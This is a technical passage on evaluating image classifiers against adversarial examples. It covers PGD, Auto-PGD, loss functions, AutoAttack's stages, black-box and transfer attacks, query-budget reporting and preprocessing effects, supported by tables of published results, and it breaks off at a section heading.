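The factor μ sets how much of the previous total carries over to the next step. If the gradient for a pixel keeps changing sign, its contributions cancel, while gradients with a consistent sign accumulate.

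Projected gradient descent (PGD) normally uses the same update as BIM but starts from a random point within ε of the image. A random start helps when the gradient at the original image leads away from the nearest error. Evaluators often run PGD several times from different starting points and count the image as failed if any run succeeds. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much random starts contribute to AutoAttack. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, turning them on or off changed the final robust accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. So random starts seem to matter little for models of this kind, at least inside a strong set of attacks.

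Step size matters more than the number of steps. An attack that takes five steps of one level can't move a pixel by more than five levels, so at ε = 8 it leaves part of the perturbation budget unused. Large steps can repeatedly overshoot a perturbation that would cause a misclassification. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε, and found that the loss usually stopped rising after a few steps, at a value that depended on the step size. Only the very small steps kept increasing the loss, and they didn't produce better final results. An attack reported as "PGD with 1,000 steps" may therefore be no stronger than one with 50.

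### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to choose the step size itself, leaving the evaluator to set only the number of steps. It starts with a step size η of 2ε, the full width of the range that each pixel may cover, so early steps can jump from one edge of the range to the other. The update adds some momentum:

$$u^{(k+1)}=\Pi\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big),$$

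$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\big(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(u^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\big).$$

At certain checkpoints, the attack decides whether to halve η. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

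1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. At step 22, for example, APGD keeps the current step size only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss.
2. APGD did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles. If the loss repeatedly goes 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and back to 1.0, three in four steps raise it, which is just enough to pass the first test. But the best loss stays at 1.3, so the attack is making no progress.

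After each halving, APGD continues from the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps search a smaller area, so it makes sense to start them from that point. At ε = 8 levels, the step size starts at 16 and falls to 1 after four halvings. A longer run also has a longer first interval, so APGD with 1,000 steps explores more widely than APGD with 100 instead of just extending the shorter run.

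Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. With the standard cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. On most of the others, PGD did best with a very large step size, 2ε. Croce and Hein think that the gradients of these models are misleading, so jumping almost at random works better than following the gradient carefully.

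### Which loss to maximise

Cross-entropy is the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. The classifier first turns its logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the loss is −log p_y. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the classifier is almost certain of the correct label, 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are close to zero, so every term in the gradient is multiplied by a tiny number. An L∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so this would not matter in exact arithmetic. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. When the gradient is rounded to zero, its sign is also zero, and the attack does not change the pixels.

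A classifier can reach this state without becoming any more robust. Multiplying all of its logits by 100 doesn't change the ranking of the labels, so every prediction stays the same, but the probabilities become far more extreme.

The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss avoids probabilities altogether. It compares the correct label's logit with the highest of the others:

$$\mathrm{CW}=\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y .$$

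This is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and its gradient does not shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. It still changes in proportion to the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause numerical trouble here as well. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where π₁ and π₃ are the labels with the highest and third-highest logits. If a model replaces every logit z with az + c, for some positive a, the constant c cancels in each difference and a cancels between the top and the bottom of the fraction. DLR is therefore the same function of the image before and after rescaling, and it has the same gradient. The table shows what happens to an image whose correct label has the highest logit.

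| Logits | 1 − p_y in the cross-entropy gradient | CW loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 0) | 0.12 | −2 | −0.4 |
| (50, 30, 0) | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.4 |
| (500, 300, 0) | 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 | −200 | −0.4 |

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence from 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031, after dividing the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and the attack achieved very little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective without changing the model's predictions. Although APGD is better than PGD at maximising the loss, it still left this model with a robust accuracy of 79.67% when it used cross-entropy, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. APGD with a targeted version of DLR reduced the robust accuracy to 41.16%.

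Across the 43 models, the choice of loss made more difference than the improved step size. The table gives the average robust accuracy, and a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step size ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Switching from PGD to APGD lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while switching from cross-entropy to CW or DLR lowered it by more than 4. CW and DLR were close on average, but on individual models CW left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. On models trained for L2 robustness, all three losses gave similar results.

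Cross-entropy is still useful against classifiers with random components. An image that barely crosses into the wrong label on one run may cross back on the next, and maximising cross-entropy makes this less likely by driving down the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Croce and Hein got their best results on such classifiers with cross-entropy.

DLR needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on a classifier that only separates genuine documents from forged ones. It also needs the logits themselves. If the network's last layer converts them to probabilities, these may round to exactly 1 and 0, and then DLR has no gradient either.

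### How AutoAttack runs

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that evaluators don't have to tune anything. The standard version runs them in this order:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy**, untargeted, for 100 steps and with no restarts.
2. **APGD with targeted DLR**, for 100 steps on each of nine wrong labels.
3. **Targeted FAB**, also for 100 steps on each of nine wrong labels. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and it succeeds if that change is no larger than ε.
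4. **Square Attack**, with one run of up to 5,000 queries. It changes random square patches and uses only the classifier's scores.

The nine target labels are the wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong label. On ImageNet it covers nine out of 999, and for a classifier with 16 document types it would cover nine out of 15. The loss for a target t is

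$$\text{Targeted-DLR}=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}.$$

The denominator uses an average because the original one would equal the numerator if t were the label in third place. The loss would then be −1 everywhere nearby, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

AutoAttack originally used untargeted versions of the DLR and FAB attacks. It switched to targeted versions in August 2020, according to *AutoAttack*, the software's documentation (Croce and Hein, 2020). One reason was that each step of untargeted FAB needs a separate gradient for every label, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The other was that the targeted attacks were stronger. In Croce and Hein's comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted DLR attack with nine targets beat the untargeted one with five restarts on 35 of 36 models.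 The largest gain was 12.5 points, on a model whose accuracy under attack fell from 48.4% to 35.9%.

An image counts as correct only if it survives all four attacks. This is stricter than taking the best single attack, because different attacks break different images. On one CIFAR-10 model, the four attacks left 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2% of images correct when Croce and Hein ran them separately, but only 29.4% survived all of them. The software saves time by running each attack only on images that survived the earlier ones, which gives the same kind of worst-case score.

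Melis and colleagues recorded what each stage adds. The table shows two of their CIFAR-10 models, a strong adversarially trained network and a defence known to have masked gradients, each tested on 1,000 images at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Passes are the average number of forward and backward passes per image, and all figures are cumulative.

| After this stage | Adversarially trained: passes | Time | Robust accuracy | Masked gradients: passes | Time | Robust accuracy |
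|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 196 | 74 s | 71.4% | 142 | 22 s | 35.7% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 1,440 | 556 s | 67.8% | 629 | 193 s | 24.4% |
| Targeted FAB | 3,290 | 1,258 s | 67.8% | 1,267 | 359 s | 24.4% |
| Square Attack | 6,683 | 2,449 s | 67.8% | 1,818 | 672 s | 13.5% |

On the adversarially trained network, FAB and Square Attack took 77% of the time and broke no further images. Two other adversarially trained models gave almost the same result, and Melis and colleagues conclude that the last two stages aren't worth the time they take on models like these. On the model with masked gradients, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by another 10.9 points. An evaluator testing a new defence usually doesn't know whether it masks gradients, and Square Attack is one way to find out. The case for dropping FAB is stronger, since it broke at most about one extra image in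 1,000 on any of the four models.

Square Attack also did unusually well on MNIST. For one of the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, robust accuracy was 99.1% after APGD with cross-entropy, 94.2% after the targeted version, and 90.9% after Square Attack. Square Attack adds little on photographs, but scanned pages are mostly black and white, like MNIST images, so leaving it out of a document evaluation would be risky.

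### The 2020 test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers that had proposed defences, and compared the results with the robust accuracy reported in each paper. Of the 49 models without random components, 48 scored lower under AutoAttack than in the original paper. Thirteen fell by more than 10 points, and eight of those fell by more than 30. The exception scored 0.03 points higher than in its original paper, which had used an attack requiring far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The table shows four CIFAR-10 models, the first three at ε = 8/255 and the last at 0.031.

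| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 58.6% |
| New training loss | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
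| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

For standard adversarial training, three of the four attacks gave results within half a point of each other, and the original figure was only 3 points too high. The other rows show why AutoAttack needs different kinds of attack. In the third row, APGD with cross-entropy barely affected the model, but the targeted DLR attack made it fail on every image. In the last row, FAB broke no images, while Square Attack did better than any gradient attack. Targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four. Its result was never more than 12 points above the best attack's on the same model, while the gap reached 59 points for FAB and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

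The rankings also changed. The second defence in the table had appeared more than 11 points ahead of standard adversarial training, but under AutoAttack it was almost 15 points behind.

Croce and Hein also tested nine classifiers with random components, and robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points for seven. Such a classifier gives a slightly different gradient each time, so APGD averages 20 gradients before each step (expectation over transformation, or EoT). The software now has a separate version for these models, AutoAttack-rand, which runs only APGD, once with cross-entropy and once with untargeted DLR.

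These results reflect the defences and evaluation habits of 2018 to 2020. Many later papers report AutoAttack scores themselves, so large drops of this kind have become harder to find, but the software's own list includes a later entry that had reported 71.22% and scored 1.35% under AutoAttack. The same list includes three models from a single 2020 paper that had reported 65.87%, 62.76% and 57.14%, and AutoAttack gave 65.88%, 62.80% and 57.20%. The reported figures came from combining AutoAttack with another strong multi-target attack, as Croce and colleagues explain. The extra attack barely lowered the accuracy of these adversarially trained models beyond what AutoAttack achieved alone.

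### Limits and warning flags

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Three of its four components depend on gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, has a limited query budget. When gradients are useless, the evaluation depends mostly on a single run of Square Attack. This happened with the k-winners-take-all model, whose output jumps as the pixels change. AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 18.50%, but Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.40% by running Square Attack 30 times from different random starts.

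The problem became apparent when Square Attack lowered the score by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. White-box attacks should normally do at least as well as black-box ones, so a large further drop suggests that the gradient attacks did not work properly. RobustBench flags such results as potentially unreliable, and its maintainers then try further attacks adapted to the model. Since September 2021, AutoAttack has also included automatic checks that warn the user when the standard version may be unsuitable or too weak.

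RobustBench avoids some of these problems by excluding classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with random components, and classifiers that run an optimisation procedure for each image they label. Croce and colleagues argue that these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard attack handles them reliably. A document classifier that rounds its input to whole brightness levels has zero gradients almost everywhere, so evaluators can't trust the result of running standard AutoAttack on it end to end.

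A defence may have masked gradients even if Square Attack gives no warning. If the defence is also randomised, its output scores can be too noisy to show whether a change made by Square Attack has helped. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes randomised ensembles of models with masked gradients that came close to the best known AutoAttack scores, even though an attacker can get around the masking.

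Some attacks of the same general type are stronger than AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews work on imbalanced gradients, where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and pulls the attack in a poor direction. An attack that treats the parts separately did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. *Adversarial Frontiers* criticises AutoAttack's fixed settings because they give evaluators no systematic way to trade attack strength against compute, and its own sets of attacks match or beat AutoAttack on most defences.

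### What evaluators run beside it

Recent evaluations still use AutoAttack, but they often modify it or add other tests. Some reduce the computation it needs. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts APGD from 100 steps to 40 and uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. The paper argues that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed within a few steps and that extra steps rarely succeed on the others. Melis and colleagues report results that support leaving out FAB, but they didn't test shorter runs. The paper uses the same shortened attack on all its models, so comparing them with each other is reasonable, but comparing their scores with those on RobustBench is less safe because RobustBench uses the full attack.

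In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) ran the four attacks at several L∞ limits on 1,024 images, so their conclusions do not depend on a single ε. Talluri runs a quick check for masked gradients before AutoAttack, so evaluators learn early whether they need a different kind of attack.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually wide set of attacks on a new type of network. The network's units behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states, which makes it a randomised classifier. It was trained without adversarial examples. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.81%, and the table shows its robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

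| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack-rand | 76.63% |
| PGD images made on another network | 70.59% |

Habibi and colleagues take some reassurance from the first six rows. Longer PGD runs broke more images, and Square Attack did worse than the gradient attacks, as it should when gradients are informative. But in the last row, images crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50, without any access to the model, fooled it more often than AutoAttack-rand did with full access. Like a large gain from Square Attack, this suggests that the gradient attacks on this model are missing many adversarial examples.

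The paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score further. Its headline figure is still 76.63%, which it compares with 71.29% for the best earlier randomised defence under AutoAttack-rand. The model's measured robust accuracy should be at most 70.59%, which is below the earlier defence's score, although that defence might also do worse against a wider set of attacks. A worst-case count over all the attacks in the table would probably bring the model's figure below 70.59%.

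## Attacks that use only outputs or a substitute model

Someone who uploads scans to a company's document classifier usually has no access to its weights, but can still attack it by sending images and reading the outputs, or by crafting images against a different network and submitting those. Evaluators include these black-box attacks partly because they match what outsiders can do, and partly because they can find errors that white-box attacks miss when gradients are masked. They are a poor replacement for white-box attacks because they usually find fewer errors when the gradients are reliable.

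### Estimating a gradient from scores

Score-based attacks read the classifier's score for each label. Uesato and colleagues turned a general optimisation method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), into an attack of this kind. It lowers the margin J, which is the correct label's score minus the highest of the others. At each step, the attack draws n random patterns v₁, …, vₙ, each with one entry of +1 or −1 per pixel value. It then queries the classifier on two images for each pattern, x + cv and x − cv, where c is a small number, and estimates the gradient as

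$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{J(x+c\,v_i)-J(x-c\,v_i)}{2c}\;v_i .$$

Finally, it moves the image a short distance against ĝ and projects it back inside the limit.

The linear classifier from the FGSM example shows why this works. The gradient of its margin is its weight vector, (2, −1, 0.5), and the fraction in the formula is the sum of each weight times the corresponding sign in v.

| Pattern v | Fraction | Estimate from this pair |
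|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
| (+1, −1, +1) | 3.5 | (3.5, −3.5, 3.5) |
| (+1, +1, −1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| (+1, −1, −1) | 2.5 | (2.5, −2.5, −2.5) |
| Average | | (2, −1, 0.5) |

Each pair gives a poor estimate because it mixes the effects of the three pixels, but averaging over every pattern cancels the errors. An image with thousands of pixels has too many patterns to try, so the estimate stays noisy and the attack needs many pairs.

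With n pairs of queries per step, an attack of T steps makes 2nT queries. For 100 pairs and 100 steps, that is 20,000 queries per image, or 20 million for a sample of 1,000 images. PGD with 100 steps needs only 100 gradients per image.

SPSA compares scores at two separate points, so it can work where the exact gradient is zero or erratic, but it needs scores that change when the image changes slightly. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a deliberately useless defence that adds random noise to the image, then returns 1 for the top label and 0 for the rest. The 0-or-1 scores defeat SPSA, and the noise defeats an attack that uses only the label.

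Random noise can also disrupt SPSA. The table shows the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 defences that Dong and colleagues tested at an L∞ limit of 8/255, with at most 20,000 queries per image for the score-based attacks. NATTACK, the last attack, searches for a probability distribution of changes that are likely to cause errors, instead of estimating a gradient.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Ensemble of diverse networks | Random noise inside the network |
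|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 94.1% | 86.1% |
| BIM, white-box | 48.3% | 12.2% | 23.5% |
| SPSA | 61.1% | 9.7% | 78.7% |
| NATTACK | 48.6% | 2.4% | 48.6% |

The white-box attack, which averaged the random gradients, made the randomised network misclassify most of its images, although the network would be the most robust of the three if judged by SPSA alone. For the ensemble, however, both black-box attacks were more effective than the white-box one, which suggests that the ensemble's gradients are partly misleading.

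### Random search with squares

Square Attack, the last stage of AutoAttack, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe the L∞ version as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour in a stripe up or down by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, move every value in the square to ε above or ε below the original, with the same direction throughout the square.
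3. Query the classifier. Keep the change if the margin fell, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the label is wrong or the queries run out, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

With a limit of 10,000 queries, the area of the squares halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On a 224 × 224 image with the ImageNet settings, their sides shrink from 50 pixels to 3.

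Square perturbations are well suited to attacking convolutional networks, whose filters each process a small square patch. A square fully covers more of these patches than any other shape of the same area. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images and an ordinary ResNet-50. Every version of the attack in the table started from stripes and fooled the network on every image that the network had classified correctly.

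| Pixels changed at each step | Direction of change | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Random for each value | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Same within each colour | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for each value | 153 | 15 |
| Square | Same within each colour | 73 | 11 |

The ε here was 0.05, more than three times the usual 4/255, and the network had no defence. Robust models are much harder to break. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that, at ε = 4/255, Square Attack had a 16% success rate on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 44% for AutoAttack.

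Square Attack is most useful where gradients are masked. Andriushchenko and colleagues took an MNIST network trained for L∞ robustness and attacked it under an L2 limit of 2.5. PGD left a robust accuracy of 69.2% after one run and 36.0% after 100 restarts, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. SignHunter, another score-based attack, left 94.9%, so being black-box wasn't enough by itself. SignHunter tried only changes of equal size at every pixel, which are a small part of what an L2 limit allows.

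### Attacks that see only the label

If the classifier returns only a label, small changes to a correctly classified image usually don't change the output. Decision-based attacks therefore start from an image that the classifier already labels differently and move it toward the original. To attack an image of an invoice, for example, an attacker might start from a scanned letter, blend the two images, and use binary search to find the blend at which the label flips. Ten queries locate that point to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images.

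*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced the Boundary Attack, which moves a misclassified image along the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. Each step combines a random sideways move with a small move toward the original image, and the attack keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The perturbation shrinks as the attack continues.

HopSkipJump chooses its direction more carefully. From a point x near the boundary, it sends B images, each a distance α away in a random direction u_b. It records φ = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, then averages:

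$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\varphi(x+\alpha u_b)\,u_b .$$

The average points roughly toward the wrong label. The method resembles SPSA, but each query returns only a yes or no, so the attack needs many queries.

These attacks return the smallest perturbation they find for each image. To get robust accuracy at a given ε, evaluators count an image as correct if the classifier labelled the unperturbed image correctly and the attack found no error within ε.

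### Transfer attacks and the choice of substitute

A transfer attack needs no feedback from the target. The attacker picks a public network that does the same task, or trains a new one to imitate the target's answers, and runs a white-box attack on this substitute. The evaluator then runs the altered images through the target and counts the errors.

Comparisons of how well attacks transfer are fair only if the perturbations are the same size, because an attack may transfer better just by changing the image more. In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) ran each attack on a substitute at full strength, clipped the results to the same series of L∞ limits, and rounded them to whole brightness levels before testing the target. Clipping may disadvantage the Carlini–Wagner attack, which keeps the L2 length small and may lose its largest changes. An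 attack designed for each limit would probably do better.

The choice of substitute model can matter more than the choice of attack. Djilani and colleagues compared ordinary substitutes with adversarially trained ones on 5,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the target's predicted label, even if the original prediction was wrong. Other methods use more than one substitute. GHOST creates randomly varied copies of a single substitute and attacks those, while BASES attacks several substitutes at once and uses queries to the target to weight them.

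| Target | Attack | Ordinary substitutes | Robust substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | GHOST | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | BASES | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L | GHOST | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L | BASES | 1.26% | 12.55% |

AutoAttack fooled Swin-L on about 26% of images, twice the best figure in the table. An evaluator who used only ordinary substitutes would conclude that Swin-L is almost impossible to fool. BASES may have gained partly because its robust substitutes included Swin-B, a smaller network with the same design and kind of training as Swin-L. But GHOST still improved fifteenfold with a robust network of a different design.

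Attacks that use substitute models can also change how defences rank. One defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one ranked second among the nine models against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks succeeded against it more often than against models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the cause is the ordinary network, which resembles the substitutes.

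The complete classifier applies the transformation g before the network f. Attacking f alone and then testing the resulting images on the complete classifier is also a transfer attack, with f as the substitute. Uesato and colleagues describe a defence that lost almost no accuracy under a transfer attack although its true robust accuracy was 0%.

Evaluators can't try every substitute model, so *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes choosing some that resemble the target and some that don't. Similarity is measured with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which calculates how alike each network's internal activations are for every pair of test inputs, then compares the two networks' results on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper suggests using more than two substitutes, preferably five, including at least one with a similarity of about 0.55 or more and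 one with a similarity of about 0.35 or less. A regression would then estimate risk from the attack results.

They report no experiments with this method. The thresholds come from earlier work in which most pairs of convolutional networks scored between 0.32 and 0.57. The Swin-L results suggest that the selected substitutes should also differ in training method, whatever their CKA scores. As in AutoAttack, an image should count as failed if any attempt succeeds, because an average over substitutes can hide the most damaging one.

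### Query attacks on the complete classifier

Cropping, resizing or compressing an image before it reaches the network makes query attacks less efficient because it discards some of the changes they try. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini call these steps preprocessors and measured their effect in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. They ran four decision-based attacks on a ResNet-18 with 1,000 ImageNet images and 5,000 queries per image, and tuned each attack separately for each preprocessor. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations that untargeted HopSkipJump found, where smaller values mean a stronger attack.

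| Step before the network | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, keeping nearest pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Geometry explains the third row. Nearest-pixel resizing keeps about one pixel in 21, so if a perturbation is spread evenly over the large image, only 1/√21 of its L2 length reaches the network. It therefore has to be about 4.6 times as long to have the same effect, which matches the measured ratio of 16.5 to 3.6.

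For cropping and resizing, the improved attack shrinks the image to the size the network uses and searches at that size. It then calculates the smallest change to the full-size image that produces the small image it found. This shortcut doesn't work for rounding or JPEG because their outputs jump from one value to another. For these, the attack applies the preprocessing step g to its random trial images, estimates the gradient from the changes that remain, and passes it back through a smooth approximation of g.

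With JPEG, accounting for g reduces the average perturbation from well above the customary L2 limit of 3.0 to well below it. This average is also smaller than the one for the network without compression, so compression seems to have made this classifier easier to fool. Extra queries don't make up for ignoring g. When another attack, QEBA, ignored g, its perturbations stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries and never became as small as those from the version that accounts for g.

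Accounting for preprocessing restores less of an attack's effectiveness when the pipeline applies several steps in sequence. With resizing, then cropping, then JPEG compression, targeted QEBA needed an average perturbation of 283.1 when it ignored these steps and 153.7 when it accounted for them, compared with 19.1 for the network without preprocessing.

An attacker can often work out g from labels. Sitawarin and colleagues first use about 40 queries to find two images that differ by one level in one pixel but get different labels. Almost any further change to the network's input will make the labels agree. They then guess a form of g and alter both images in ways that this g would erase. If the labels still differ after repeated trials, the guess is probably right. On public models, this took about 50 queries for cropping, 70 for JPEG quality and 632 for an arbitrary resize, or 49 if the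 attacker tried only common sizes. The attacker needs these queries only once and can then attack any number of images, which supports the usual assumption that the attacker knows g.

### How to report query budgets

A query budget should state the maximum number of queries per image, including all restarts. AutoAttack gives Square Attack one run of 5,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it 50 times with up to 20,000 queries each on an adversarially trained MNIST network, for a total of up to a million queries per image, and came within 0.12 points of the best white-box result. Both tests count as "Square Attack" in a results table, although the second allows 200 times as many queries.

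Papers often average query counts over successful attacks only, which makes an attack that fails on hard images look efficient. The table compares Square Attack with SimBA, an older score-based attack, on an ordinary Inception v3 network at an L2 limit of 5 and a maximum of 10,000 queries. The last row, calculated from the first two, counts every failure as 10,000 queries.

| Measure | SimBA | Square Attack |
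|---|---|---|
| Images it failed to break | 35.5% | 7.1% |
| Average queries, own successes | 651 | 1,100 |
| Average queries, images that all three tested attacks broke | 647 | 352 |
| Average queries, failures included | about 3,970 | about 1,730 |

SimBA looks faster in the second row only because it failed on many of the images that took Square Attack longest. A curve of robust accuracy against queries, which Dong and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem and shows how two attacks compare at any number of queries up to the smaller of their query limits. The comparison also requires that both attacks use the same images, norm, ε and goal, and receive the same kind of output, since a score carries more information than a label.

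Evaluators should separately count the queries used to tune the attack or identify g, because the attacker can spread them over many images. Sitawarin and colleagues found that tuning usually reduced the perturbation by a factor of about 1.5, and in one case by a factor of 15. For transfer attacks, evaluators should report which substitute models they used, how each was trained, and how many altered versions of each image they sent to the target.

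Even a complete query count may not reflect how practical an attack is. Debenedetti et al. (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a filter for malware or harmful content may suspend an account after flagging several uploads. Existing decision-based attacks send many images that such a filter would flag, so evaluations against these systems should report the number of flagged queries as well as the total.

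## Grey-scale conversion, resizing and rounding

Most deployed classifiers convert an image to grey-scale, shrink it or round its pixel values before the network receives it. What an evaluation measures depends on whether the attack changes the image before or after this step, g, and on whether the attacker accounts for g.

### Three tests and a control

| Test | What the attacker looks for | What the network receives | What the result measures |
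|---|---|---|---|
| Attack ignores g | A change δ that fools f alone | g(x + δ) | Whether g disrupts an attack made without it |
| Attack includes g | A change δ that fools f and g together | g(x + δ) | Robust accuracy of the complete classifier |
| Attack comes after g | A change η to the processed image that fools f | g(x) + η | Robust accuracy of the network on processed images |

An attack that ignores g still gives an upper bound on the complete classifier's true robust accuracy, but often a loose one. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested attacks of this kind on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The attacker knew the network but not the defence. Without a defence, most of the attacks fooled the network nearly every time. When the researchers averaged its predictions over 30 random crops of each attacked image, 40% to 60% of the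 predictions were correct, against 76% on unaltered images. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* notes that defences that process the input have since proved largely ineffective against white-box attackers.

An attack after g is realistic if the attacker has access to the processed image. For example, a phone app might shrink a photograph before uploading it, and the user could alter the smaller file. In this kind of attack, ε limits the change to the processed image. An attacker who can only submit the original may not be able to produce the same change, so the result is not necessarily a bound on the robust accuracy of the complete classifier.

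Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, compared two of these tests on CIFAR-100, using lossy compression as g. A ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 79.3% scored 45.9% when they attacked first and compressed afterwards, but 8.5% when they compressed first. They attribute the gap to compression moving images closer to the decision boundary. But the first attack did not account for the compression, and accuracy may be far below 45.9% against an attack that does. The two runs also seem to have used different values of ε. The first attack left 23.4% accuracy before compression, while the paper's tables pair the 8.5% with an uncompressed result of 10.0%. At equal ε, compressing first therefore lowered accuracy under attack by only about 1.6 points.

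Each of the three tests needs a control run with g and no attack. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate with neither g nor an attack, 80% with g alone, and 50% with both. The attack accounts for 30 points of the 40-point drop, and g accounts for the other 10.

The control must use the same settings as the attacked run. In Evans and colleagues' ImageNet tests, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 41.8% with PCA compression, which keeps only an image's main patterns of variation, and to 0.6% with a one-step attack after the compression. But they list defaults of 22 components for compression alone and 50 for compression followed by an attack. The control images therefore probably lost more detail than the attacked ones, which would make the attack look less damaging than it was.

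### Grey-scale conversion

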